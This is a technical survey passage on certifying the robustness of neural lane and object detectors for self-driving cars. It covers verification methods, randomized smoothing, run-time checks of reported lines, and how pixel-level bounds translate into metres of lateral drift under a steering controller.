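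The program needs a yes-or-no variable for every heatmap pixel, or 64 × 64 × 23 = 94,208 in total. Most pixels can never be the peak, because their highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of some other pixel. Removing their variables cut the average number to about 50 when the added objects were away from the aircraft, and to between about 800 and 2,000 when they overlapped it.

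The table gives the share of images verified when the permitted images were blends of the original and two altered versions. "Tested" is the share for which 100 random blends all met the tolerance. This share is at least as high as the true share of robust images, which is the most any verifier can prove.

| Pose tolerance | Objects away from aircraft: separate limits | Joint limit | Tested | Objects over aircraft: separate limits | Joint limit | Tested |
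|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full (10°; 4, 4 and 20 m) | 52.5% | 99.0% | 100% | 41.1% | 77.1% | 100% |
| Half | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 78.9% | 100% |
| One fifth | 0% | 72.1% | 98.4% | 0% | 43.6% | 96.7% |
| One tenth | 0% | 8.2% | 89.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 79.1% |

Both methods used the same network and images, so the gain comes entirely from stating the requirement differently. At half the tolerance, the separate limits verified nothing, presumably because each keypoint's share allowed almost no movement on such a coarse heatmap. The joint limit also fails at the strictest setting, because the first stage's bounds on the heatmaps are too loose to rule out such small errors.

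The joint method took longer on the harder images. With four altered versions showing objects over the aircraft, it took nearly four minutes per image at the full tolerance, while using separate limits took about one minute.

### Why a lane needs a joint limit

Luo and Liu illustrate their method with two keypoints whose four errors must sum to between −1 and 1. Limiting the summed error also suits lane lines, because small shifts of a line's points in the same direction add up and move the fitted line that a controller steers by.

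Suppose the program fits a straight line by least squares to ten evenly spaced points on a lane line. If an attack moves all ten points 3 pixels to the right, the fitted line also moves 3 pixels. If it moves the points alternately right and left by 3 pixels, the fitted line moves by at most 0.8 pixels, at its ends. Separate limits of 3 pixels on each point do not distinguish between these two attacks.

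Suppose the fitted line may move by no more than 3 pixels at the end nearest the car. With equal separate limits, no point could move by more than about 1.9 pixels, because the certificate must cover the case where every point shifts in the most harmful direction. The joint limit lets the points shift by 10 pixels in alternating directions, since this moves the near end by only 2.7 pixels, but it would not let all ten points shift by 4 pixels in the same direction.

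Limiting the sum of the shifts is not enough, because the sum can be zero while the line turns if the near points move left and the far points move right. The certificate should limit the fitted line's position at two distances. Each position is a weighted sum of the ten shifts, so this takes four linear inequalities, one in each direction at each distance, and fits Luo and Liu's format without changes. If the controller uses the individual points instead of a fitted line, the limits have to account for the zigzag.

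Keypoint lane detectors such as GANet don't fit the method as well, because they find a varying number of points and then group them. The row-anchor detector UFLD fits better, because its scores for each line and row work like a heatmap one pixel high. With four lines, 56 rows and 101 options per row, the program would start with 22,624 yes-or-no variables, about a quarter of the number for the aircraft. Bounding UFLD's scores for a full road image would be the harder part.

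### Detectors that choose among candidates

CLRNet-type detectors produce many candidate lines and report the one with the highest score, so a certificate also has to cover changes in which line scores highest. IoUCert handles the same problem for object detectors. According to IoUCert, earlier verifiers were mostly applied to simplified networks that output the four sides of one box. IoUCert was designed to verify versions of SSD, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3.

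These detectors start from preset boxes and predict how to shift and resize them. Given bounds on those predictions, Brückner and colleagues calculate the exact lowest and highest overlap the resulting box can have with the true one. They prove that both extremes occur among at most 169 combinations of candidate coordinates, so the program only has to check those. Converting the predictions to box corners and bounding the corners separately would make the overlap bounds looser.

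The program then finds every box that could have the highest confidence. If one box has a confidence between 0.5 and 0.9 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, either could have the highest, so both must overlap the true box well enough and have the right class. An equivalent check for a lane detector would require every line that could have the highest score to lie within the tolerance, and would ignore the other lines.

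Brückner and colleagues replaced the max-pooling layers in SSD and YOLOv3, which keep the largest value in each small area, with layers that take the average. This kept the calculations manageable, because max-pooling would have created many more cases to split. They report only a mild loss of accuracy, but they certified a retrained variant, not the original detector. They considered only images with a single object.

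Each experiment used 50 images on which the detector was correct before any change. The table shows results for runway images of 128 by 128 pixels, where $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the change.

| Detector | Change | Verified at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Verified at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | Mean time at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Brightness | 40 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 458 s |
| SSD | Contrast | 42 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 886 s |
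| YOLOv3 variant | Brightness | 50 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 381 s |
| YOLOv3 variant | Contrast | 50 of 50 | 43 of 50 | 350 s |

In every failed case, the verifier showed that the detector was not robust, and none timed out. This is more informative than an attack that finds nothing. But with only 50 images, even if every one passed, the failure rate on similar images could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

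The exact overlap calculation made the bounds more than 50% tighter than those of an earlier method, but each bound took longer to compute, and overall performance was similar.

### When the camera moves

The threat models so far change the brightness or content of the picture. A car's camera can also tilt when the car brakes or turn slightly in its mount, which changes nearly every pixel. For the illustrative camera, a one-degree sideways turn shifts the centre of the image by about 17 pixels. That moves the 10-pixel-wide painted line from the earlier example completely off its old position, a change of about 40 in ℓ2 norm. Like the change made by a road patch, this is far too large for an ℓ2 certificate to cover.

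Durand and colleagues describe the change by the camera's movement instead. Two pictures of the same flat surface are related by a homography, a 3 by 3 matrix that gives the new position of every point:

$$H = K\left(R - \tfrac{1}{d}\,t\,n^{\top}\right)K^{-1}.$$

Here $K$ contains the camera's focal length and image centre, $R$ and $t$ describe its rotation and movement, $n$ is the direction perpendicular to the surface, and $d$ is the surface's distance from the camera. The formula assumes nothing blocks the view of the surface. Durand and colleagues name road markings as one application, and a flat road without other traffic fits these assumptions well. If the camera only rotates, the scene doesn't have to be flat.

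As the camera turns, each pixel takes its value from a different place in the original image. In one example with a stop sign, a pixel changes from black to white and then to grey. The method encloses the curve of each pixel's value against camera angle between straight-line pieces, checks mathematically that the curve stays within them between the sampled angles, and passes the pieces to a verifier as limits on the image.

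Durand and colleagues tested only classifiers, and few images passed in most tests. For handwritten digits, they certified 76% of the images for sideways turns of up to 1 degree, 25% for up to 5 degrees, and none for up to 10. For traffic signs, they certified no images for any type of movement they tested, and 178 of the verification runs timed out. A classifier that reports whether a runway is visible provably kept its answer for 16% of images when the camera could shift by 10 centimetres, and for 1% when it could rotate by 1 degree. They had not trained the runway classifier for robustness.

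A classifier should give the same answer when the camera turns, but a lane detector should report a line that has moved in the image. Its certificate would therefore have to limit the distance between the reported line and the original line moved by the same homography. This seems feasible because the verifier can express its bounds as formulas in the camera angle and subtract the expected movement before it looks for the worst case.

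### How far this is from a lane detector

The next table lists the largest or slowest case in each study and how many values can vary independently in the set of altered images.

| Work | Network | Change covered | Independent values | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | ResNet-18, 12 million parameters, 256 × 256 input | Blends with four images, each with a given 3 × 3 square on the aircraft | 4 | 26 minutes |
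| Luo and Liu | 657,000 parameters, 64 × 64 input | Blends with four images, each with an object on the aircraft | 4 | 4 minutes |
| Brückner and colleagues | SSD, 11 million parameters, 128 × 128 input | Contrast | 1 | 15 minutes |
| Durand and colleagues | Traffic-sign classifiers | One camera rotation or shift | 1 | 89 minutes |

The networks are not the main obstacle. Several lane detectors that Feng and colleagues compared also use ResNet-18 as their backbone, and an 800 by 320 colour image has only about four times as many values as the largest input in the table. Shrinking the image may also be acceptable, because when a TuSimple image is reduced to 256 pixels wide, each pixel spans 5 original ones, well below the 20-pixel tolerance.

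The permitted changes are much further from what a lane certificate needs. An attacker can freely choose 36,000 colour values in a patch of 200 by 60 pixels, compared with four blending weights. Verifiers designed for patches have so far handled only tiny networks. Current methods therefore look able to certify a small row-anchor detector against changes in brightness or contrast, but not against an arbitrary patch.

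Brückner and colleagues list attention layers, which transformers are built around, among the components that remain very difficult for verifiers. The polynomial detector LSTR is a transformer, and comma.ai describes the network that now produces openpilot's driving action as one too.

None of these methods is fast enough to verify images as a car's camera records them. At 20 images a second, the camera would record more than 30,000 images in the 26 minutes it took to verify the ResNet-18 network on one. Engineers could still use verification to compare detectors on a test set before release.

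### Checking each lane line as it appears

Run-time checks examine only the current output and give no bound over all attacks. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to openpilot, which then still steered by lane lines. A conventional safety monitor has to interpret the scene itself, which makes it nearly as complicated as the system it supervises. In *Certified Control*, the main software instead has to supply evidence that its proposed action is safe, and a small monitor checks that evidence. The paper calls this evidence a "certificate", but it is not a bound of the kind discussed so far. Checking a proposed line is much easier than finding one, so the monitor can be simple enough to verify formally.

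For lanes, the monitor receives the image and the two lines openpilot found. It checks whether the lines have a plausible shape and spacing, and uses classical image processing to check whether the image has markings along them. Neither check uses a neural network, so there is no particular reason to expect a pattern that exploits the detector's training to fool them.

*Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Ju and Wagner, 2021) instead used a small neural network to check whether each reported line is a real lane line, regardless of which detector produced it. The check detected 98% of patch attacks and 96% of attacks that made limited changes to the image and were not designed to evade the check. It also accepted at least 95% of the true lines. It added about 10% to the detector's running time, far less than median smoothing adds.

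The false alarms would still be a problem in a car. With two lines and 20 images a second, a 5% rejection rate means two false alarms a second on average. The software could wait for several rejections in a row, but Sato and colleagues' road patch needed only about 0.9 seconds, or 18 images, to push a car out of its lane. Waiting for five rejections would take more than a quarter of that time.

An attacker who knows about the check can also try to pass it. When Xu, Ju and Wagner designed attacks to fool both the detector and the checking network, the share of missed attacks rose from 4% to 10%. A better search for attacks might get past the check more often. The misses also won't be spread evenly over time, because a patch that passes the check in one image will probably pass it in the next, which looks almost the same.

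A classical check forces the attacker to leave something visible. The Dirty Road Patch contains nothing as bright as a lane line, so a test for bright markings should catch the false line it causes. White stickers or paint would pass this test, because there is a real bright strip where the detector reports a line. If the attacker paints both lines at the usual spacing, they also pass the geometric test. The road then looks like one that really is marked that way, so no check based on this image alone can tell the two apart.

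A strict check for visible markings would also reject a line that UFLD had correctly placed behind a truck, but relaxing the check for worn or hidden markings would make attacks easier.

The guarantee for an accepted line depends on the test. Suppose a classical test accepts a line only if it finds a bright strip within 10 pixels of it at every row. An accepted line then follows a bright strip to within 10 pixels, even under attack. But the strip may not be a lane marking, and the test doesn't limit how far an attack can move the line from where the detector would otherwise have put it. The attacker can also make the test reject lines, which leaves the car without a usable lane line.

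A network that checks the detector's reported lines may be easier to verify than the detector itself. If the checking network took only a 64 by 64 pixel crop around part of a reported line as input, that input would be as small as the one Luo and Liu used. A verifier could then prove, for a given crop of bare road, that no change in brightness or contrast within a stated range makes the network accept a line.

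## From a bound on the lane line to a bound on lateral offset

Most of the bounds so far are in pixels, but a car's room in its lane is measured in metres. Simple geometry converts pixels to metres. It is harder to bound how far the car will drift as it steers by one image after another.

### From pixels to metres

Take a level camera $h$ metres above a flat road, with a focal length of $f$ pixels. A point on the road $z$ metres ahead and $X$ metres to the side appears $u$ pixels to the side of the image centre and $d$ rows below the horizon, where

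$$u = \frac{fX}{z}, \qquad d = \frac{fh}{z}.$$

Dividing the first equation by the second removes both $f$ and $z$ and leaves $X = uh/d$. A sideways error of $\Delta u$ pixels in that row is therefore an error on the road of

$$\Delta X = \frac{\Delta u \cdot h}{d} \text{ metres}.$$

The focal length is needed only to calculate how far ahead the row is. The table uses an illustrative camera 1.2 metres above the road with a focal length of 900 pixels.

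| Rows below the horizon | Distance ahead | Error of 10 pixels | Error of 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.8 m | 0.12 m | 0.24 m |
| 54 | 20 m | 0.22 m | 0.44 m |
| 20 | 54 m | 0.60 m | 1.20 m |

Shifting a line by 10 pixels in every row is the same as turning it by about 0.6 degrees around the camera, so the steering software calculates that the car is pointing slightly the wrong way.

### What the conversion takes for granted

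The formula requires the true row of the horizon. A pitch error of only 0.3 degrees can make the software place the horizon 5 rows too low. It then treats row 20 as row 15, and a line 1.8 metres to the side appears to be 2.4 metres away. In row 100, the same mistake adds only 0.09 metres.

A pitch error multiplies all sideways distances in a row by the same factor. If the car is in the middle of a straight lane, the errors in the left and right lines cancel when the software averages the two lines, but on a bend they don't. An error in the camera's sideways direction never cancels, because it shifts both lines the same way. A 0.3-degree error moves the lane centre by 0.06 metres at a distance of 10.8 metres and by 0.28 metres at 54 metres. A 4-centimetre error in the camera's height, perhaps from a heavy load, changes all sideways distances by about 3%.

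A steady slope causes no error, since the car tilts with the road, but a change of slope ahead does. If the road starts to climb at 1% from 24 metres ahead, it has risen by 0.3 metres at 54 metres. The formula then places that point 72 metres ahead and again gives a line a lateral offset of 2.4 metres instead of 1.8. A point on a bend with a radius of 500 metres would seem to lie on one with a radius of 667 metres.

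These errors occur without tampering, and a certificate for the detector doesn't cover them. Engineers who can bound the errors in pitch, direction, height and slope can compute the worst case over those ranges and widen the band to include it. LSTR is a special case because it predicts the camera's tilt from the image, so an attack could change the tilt too. The program can project each noisy copy using the tilt predicted for that copy before it sorts the positions. The percentile lemma then covers changes in the tilt, but not error in the tilt predicted from a clean image.

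Sato and Chen avoided the problem by setting the projection by hand. The camera's position and the ground's tilt differed between their scenes, so they adjusted a separate projection for each scene until the simulated car could drive along a straight lane. A real car has to estimate the camera's position and the ground's tilt itself.

### Certifying the lane centre

The lane centre at a given distance is the average of the left and right positions. If a certificate bounds the left line to within ±0.12 metres and the right line to within ±0.20 metres, the average of the two reported positions stays within ±0.16 metres.

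The other option is to compute the centre in every noisy copy and smooth that number directly. This helps most when noise makes the lane look wider or narrower, because the two lines then move in opposite directions and the centre hardly changes. It doesn't help when noise makes the whole road appear to turn, because both lines move the same way and the band for the centre is as wide as the band for either line. If the two lines' errors are independent, normally distributed and equal in size, averaging two bands of ±0.12 metres gives ±0.12 metres, while smoothing the centre directly gives about ±0.085 metres.

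As with the coefficients of a polynomial, direct smoothing can also do worse, for example if the two lines jump sideways in different copies. But it helps when one line is often missing. If the right line is absent in a fifth of the copies and the program records it as infinity, the bands for that line and for the average are both infinite. A program that computes the centre in each copy can fall back on the left line plus half a standard lane width. In a lane 3.4 metres wide, assuming the standard 3.6 puts the centre off by 0.1 metres in those copies.

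The controller may also use more than the two lines. According to Sato and Chen, openpilot at that time also predicted a driving path and steered by the average of that path and the lane centre. Bounding the two lines would bound the lane centre but not the predicted path. The safest choice is to smooth whatever number the controller receives.

### How much room a lane leaves

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres on each side. Even without an attack, cars in Sato and Chen's simulations strayed up to about 0.2 metres from the lane centre within one second, which leaves 0.7 metres for the attacker. In the illustrative camera's image, 0.7 metres spans 58 pixels at 10.8 metres ahead, but only 12 pixels at 54 metres.

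The margin is much smaller on narrower roads. In the tests by Sato and colleagues, a car on a local road left its lane after drifting 0.285 metres. Subtracting the same 0.2 metres leaves 0.085 metres, or 7 pixels at 10.8 metres ahead. That is about half the width of one UFLD cell on TuSimple, so even a shift to the neighbouring cell could use up the margin.

These comparisons treat an error in the reported lane centre as if the car had already moved by that amount. An error of 1.2 metres at a point 54 metres ahead doesn't put the car 1.2 metres off course, because the car will receive many more images before it reaches that point.

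### Sato and Chen's test of drift against accuracy

To measure the drift itself, Sato and Chen defined the end-to-end lateral deviation, which is the car's greatest distance from the lane centre during a simulated drive:

$$\text{E2E-LD} = \max_{t \le T_E} |L_t - C_t|.$$

Here $L_t$ is the car's sideways position at frame $t$, $C_t$ is the lane centre's, and $T_E$ is 20 frames, or one second. In each frame, the detector finds the lane lines and openpilot's controller turns them into a steering angle. The program then moves a simple model of the car and warps the recorded image to show the road from the new position. The steering angle can change by at most 0.25 degrees per step.

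Their second measure, the per-frame simulated lateral deviation (PSLD), needs only one image. The detector steers the car for the first step, and from then on the car follows the true lane centre:

$$\text{PSLD} = \frac{1}{T_p} \max_{1 \le t \le T_p} |\tilde L_t - C_t|.$$

Here $\tilde L_t$ is the car's position in this shorter simulation. The main results use $T_p = 10$ frames. PSLD takes little enough compute to monitor during a detector's training.

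They tested the same four detectors as in their 2021 study of patches and drawn lines. They used TuSimple only to measure accuracy, because it has no driving data, and attacked 30 clips from it to the left and to the right. For the driving tests, they created Comma2k19-LD by labelling 2,000 frames from a set of openpilot recordings. It has 100 one-second clips of a car travelling faster than 48 kilometres an hour. The attack was a road patch 3.6 metres wide and 36 metres long, starting 7 metres ahead. The table shows the averages on Comma2k19-LD.

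| Detector | Drift, no attack | Drift, patch | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.21 m | 0.48 m | 93% | 68% |
| UFLD | 0.18 m | 0.58 m | 92% | 60% |
| PolyLaneNet | 0.20 m | 0.38 m | 78% | 59% |
| LaneATT | 0.21 m | 0.72 m | 89% | 51% |

Without an attack, the vehicle drives almost equally well with all four detectors, although PolyLaneNet's accuracy is far below the others'. Under attack, the vehicle drifts least with PolyLaneNet, even though its accuracy is the second-lowest. The next table shows how strongly each measure correlated with drift across scenes, where 1 or −1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

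| Detector | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, patch | PSLD, no attack | PSLD, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | −0.65 | −0.13 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| UFLD | −0.58 | −0.24 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| PolyLaneNet | −0.60 | −0.27 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| LaneATT | −0.57 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.95 |

Without an attack, accuracy and F1 score both had correlations of −0.55 or lower with drift, which means that the car drifted less in scenes where the detector scored higher. Sato and Chen read these correlations as a sign that gains in accuracy may have made driving worse, which seems to get the sign backwards. For three of the four detectors, accuracy even correlated with drift more strongly than PSLD did when there was no attack.

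Accuracy's correlation with drift nearly disappears under attack, which makes their case against accuracy much stronger. PSLD correlates with drift far better there, but this may be partly because they computed it from the positions the car had reached during the attack. A car that had already drifted a long way probably also got a high PSLD.

PolyLaneNet lost its lead in drift under attack when Sato and Chen trained all four detectors further on similar recordings. Its accuracy without an attack rose from 78% to 93%, but its drift under the patch also rose, from 0.38 to 0.54 metres, while SCNN drifted 0.52 metres. Sato and Chen still call PolyLaneNet the most robust.

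### Why certified accuracy isn't a certified position

Suppose a certificate guarantees that a TuSimple line counts as found under every permitted attack. Then 48 of the 56 rows have to be within 20 pixels of the true line, but the other 8 can be anywhere, including right in front of the car. Even if all 56 rows pass, the line can be off by 1.2 metres at a point 54 metres ahead.

Measuring error in metres isn't enough to predict drift well. Sato and Chen also tried the average distance between the detected and true lines on the road. Its correlation with drift averaged 0.41 without an attack and 0.29 with one, compared with 0.59 and 0.95 for PSLD. They found that detectors make larger errors at distant points, so these points can dominate the average even though they matter much less for steering. A certificate should therefore bound the lane centre at the distances the controller uses.

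### How errors build up over many frames

A certificate for one image doesn't bound the combined effect of errors over many images. *AD$^2$* (2026), a study of attacks on self-driving systems, warns that errors can cascade when the car's steering changes the next camera image, and adds that few researchers have tested robustness in such a closed loop.

How far the car drifts depends on the controller. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, describe a common one, the Stanley controller. It receives the car's distance $D$ from the lane centre and the angle $\psi$ between the car and the lane, and sets the steering angle to

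$$\delta = \psi + \arctan\left(\frac{K D}{v}\right),$$

where $v$ is the speed and $K$ is a constant that sets how strongly the car corrects. In their model of the car, the sideways position $y$ changes by $v\,\sin(\theta + \delta)\,\Delta T$ in each time step $\Delta T$, where $\theta$ is the car's heading.

These equations lead to a simple bound on a straight lane. With perfect detection, $\psi = -\theta$, so the heading cancels. If the detector gets the distance wrong by $e_D$ and the angle by $e_\psi$, then for small angles

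$$y_{t+1} = (1 - K\Delta T)\,y_t + K\Delta T\,e_t, \qquad e_t = e_D + \frac{v}{K}\,e_\psi.$$

The combined error $e_t$ is the error in the reported lane centre $v/K$ metres ahead. If $K\Delta T$ is less than 1, the car's new position is a weighted average of its old position and this error. So if the error never exceeds $B$ metres and the car starts within $B$ metres of the lane centre, it stays within $B$ metres, however the attacker varies the error from frame to frame.

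For example, at 20 metres a second with $K = 1$ per second, the distance that matters is 20 metres, where an error of 20 pixels is 0.44 metres. If the error persists in every frame, at 20 frames a second, it moves the car by about 2 centimetres in the first frame and 29 centimetres after one second, but never by more than 0.44 metres, which is within the 0.7 metres of room on a highway. With a gentler controller, $K = 0.5$ per second, the distance that matters is 40 metres. The same 20 pixels are 0.89 metres there, so the car could leave its lane.

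$B$ has to include the detector's ordinary error and projection errors as well as the certified band, and the band has to hold for every image the car receives while drifting, not just for images from an undisturbed drive. The derivation also assumes that the wheels turn instantly. If steering is limited to, say, 0.25 degrees per step, an attack takes longer to move the car, but the car also takes longer to correct, so it can overshoot $B$.

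Hsieh and colleagues work in the opposite direction. They choose a region the car must stay in, then calculate how large the errors in distance and angle can be in each part of that region without the car leaving it. Program-checking tools can then verify the controller's code for all errors within these bounds. They tested this on a simulated electric vehicle that used the lane detector LaneNet. The vehicle started within 1.2 metres of the lane centre and within 15 degrees of the lane's direction, and counted as unsafe if it was more than 2 metres from the centre. This limit is generous because it applies to the middle of the front axle, so half the car could already be outside the lane.

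They measured how often LaneNet's errors stay within the safe size, and the share was above 90% under some conditions but lower under others. They didn't prove that the errors always stay within it. A certificate for the distance and angle could supply part of that proof, because it bounds how much tampering can add to the ordinary error.

### A certified prediction inside a controller

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*, connected median smoothing to a steering controller. They describe their method as the first to combine certified predictions with robust control. Their network uses the camera image to predict the tyres' cornering stiffness, not to detect lanes. Cornering stiffness determines how much sideways force the tyres produce when they slip slightly. It depends on the road surface and the weather, and ranges from 20,000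 newtons per radian on snow to 120,000 on dry asphalt.

The percentile lemma turns this prediction into an interval. The controller then chooses a speed and steering settings that keep the car stable for every stiffness in the interval. If the interval is wide, the car drives more slowly.

The guarantee assumes that the smoothed prediction $m$ on the clean image is within $\beta$ of the true stiffness. Yang and colleagues' interval runs from the smaller of $m - \beta$ and the lower percentile bound to the larger of $m + \beta$ and the upper percentile bound. They find it surprising that their theorem then holds for attacks of any size. It does so because the theorem uses the interval computed from the clean image, where $m \pm \beta$ contains the true value by assumption.

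A car under attack has only the altered image. Suppose the percentile bounds computed from that image are 60,000 and 80,000, the smoothed prediction is 70,000, and $\beta$ is 10,000. The rule gives an interval from 60,000 to 80,000, but the clean prediction could have been 80,000 and the true stiffness 90,000. To be safe, the program has to widen the percentile band by $\beta$ at each end, which gives 50,000 to 90,000. Bounds on a lane position have to be widened in the same way.

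The experiments used images from the CARLA driving simulator and two sets of real road images, RTK and RobotCar. An attack on the unsmoothed network raised the paper's instability measure from 0 to 200 on all three datasets, but with smoothing the measure stayed at 0. The table shows the speeds the controller chose with smoothing noise of 0.25. The paper gives no unit for these speeds.

| Dataset | Unsmoothed, no attack | Unsmoothed, attacked | Smoothed |
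|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 16.82 | 16.32 | 16.78 |
| RTK | 16.01 | 15.64 | 15.97 |
| RobotCar | 16.03 | 15.04 | 16.00 |

Smoothing therefore reduced speed very little. In another version, the network classified the weather or road surface instead of predicting a number, and smoothing removed only part of the instability, which fell from 200 to 6.36 on CARLA and from 37.50 to 18.99 on RTK.

Yang and colleagues don't report how wide the certified intervals for stiffness were. They give the attack size only as 255, without explaining the scale, so it is unclear whether a certificate could cover attacks of that size. They guarantee that the car's deviation from ideal behaviour stays below some constant, but don't convert that constant into metres.

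Handling an unknown lane position instead of an unknown stiffness would take a different controller. Their controller can handle an unknown stiffness because it measures the car's distance from the lane centre and can detect whether its steering is working. If an attacker falsifies that distance, the controller loses the measurement it relies on. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) address this problem in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*. They design controllers that stay safe when measurements are wrong by a limited amount, and work out how much error is tolerable, but they demonstrated the method on a simulated Segway.

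### A guarantee on the driven path

A guarantee on the driven path would also need a threat model for the whole drive instead of a single image. The failure probabilities of the sampled bounds would have to stay small when summed over thousands of frames. If the detector carries information from one frame to the next, as openpilot's did, the certificate would have to cover its memory as well as the current image. The model of the car would have to include bends, changing speed, delays and steering limits, and allow for the difference between the model and a real car.

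Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, prove a bound of this kind for networks that steer directly from images. They train a second network to generate the camera image for any position and heading of the car, with ten extra inputs for variations such as lighting. A verifier then computes every position the car could reach over a number of steps and checks that all of them are within 1 metre of the lane centre. They repeat this check for 2,000 random starting positions. At 95% confidence, the sampling error is 3 percentage points, so even if all 2,000 pass, the guarantee covers 97% of starting positions.

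The proof assumes that every real image is close to one the generator can produce. Ma and colleagues checked this by measuring the average difference on test images, but the proof requires a limit on the largest difference. A patch unlike anything in the generator's training data could easily exceed that limit. The lane-following images were also greyscale and only 8 by 16 pixels.
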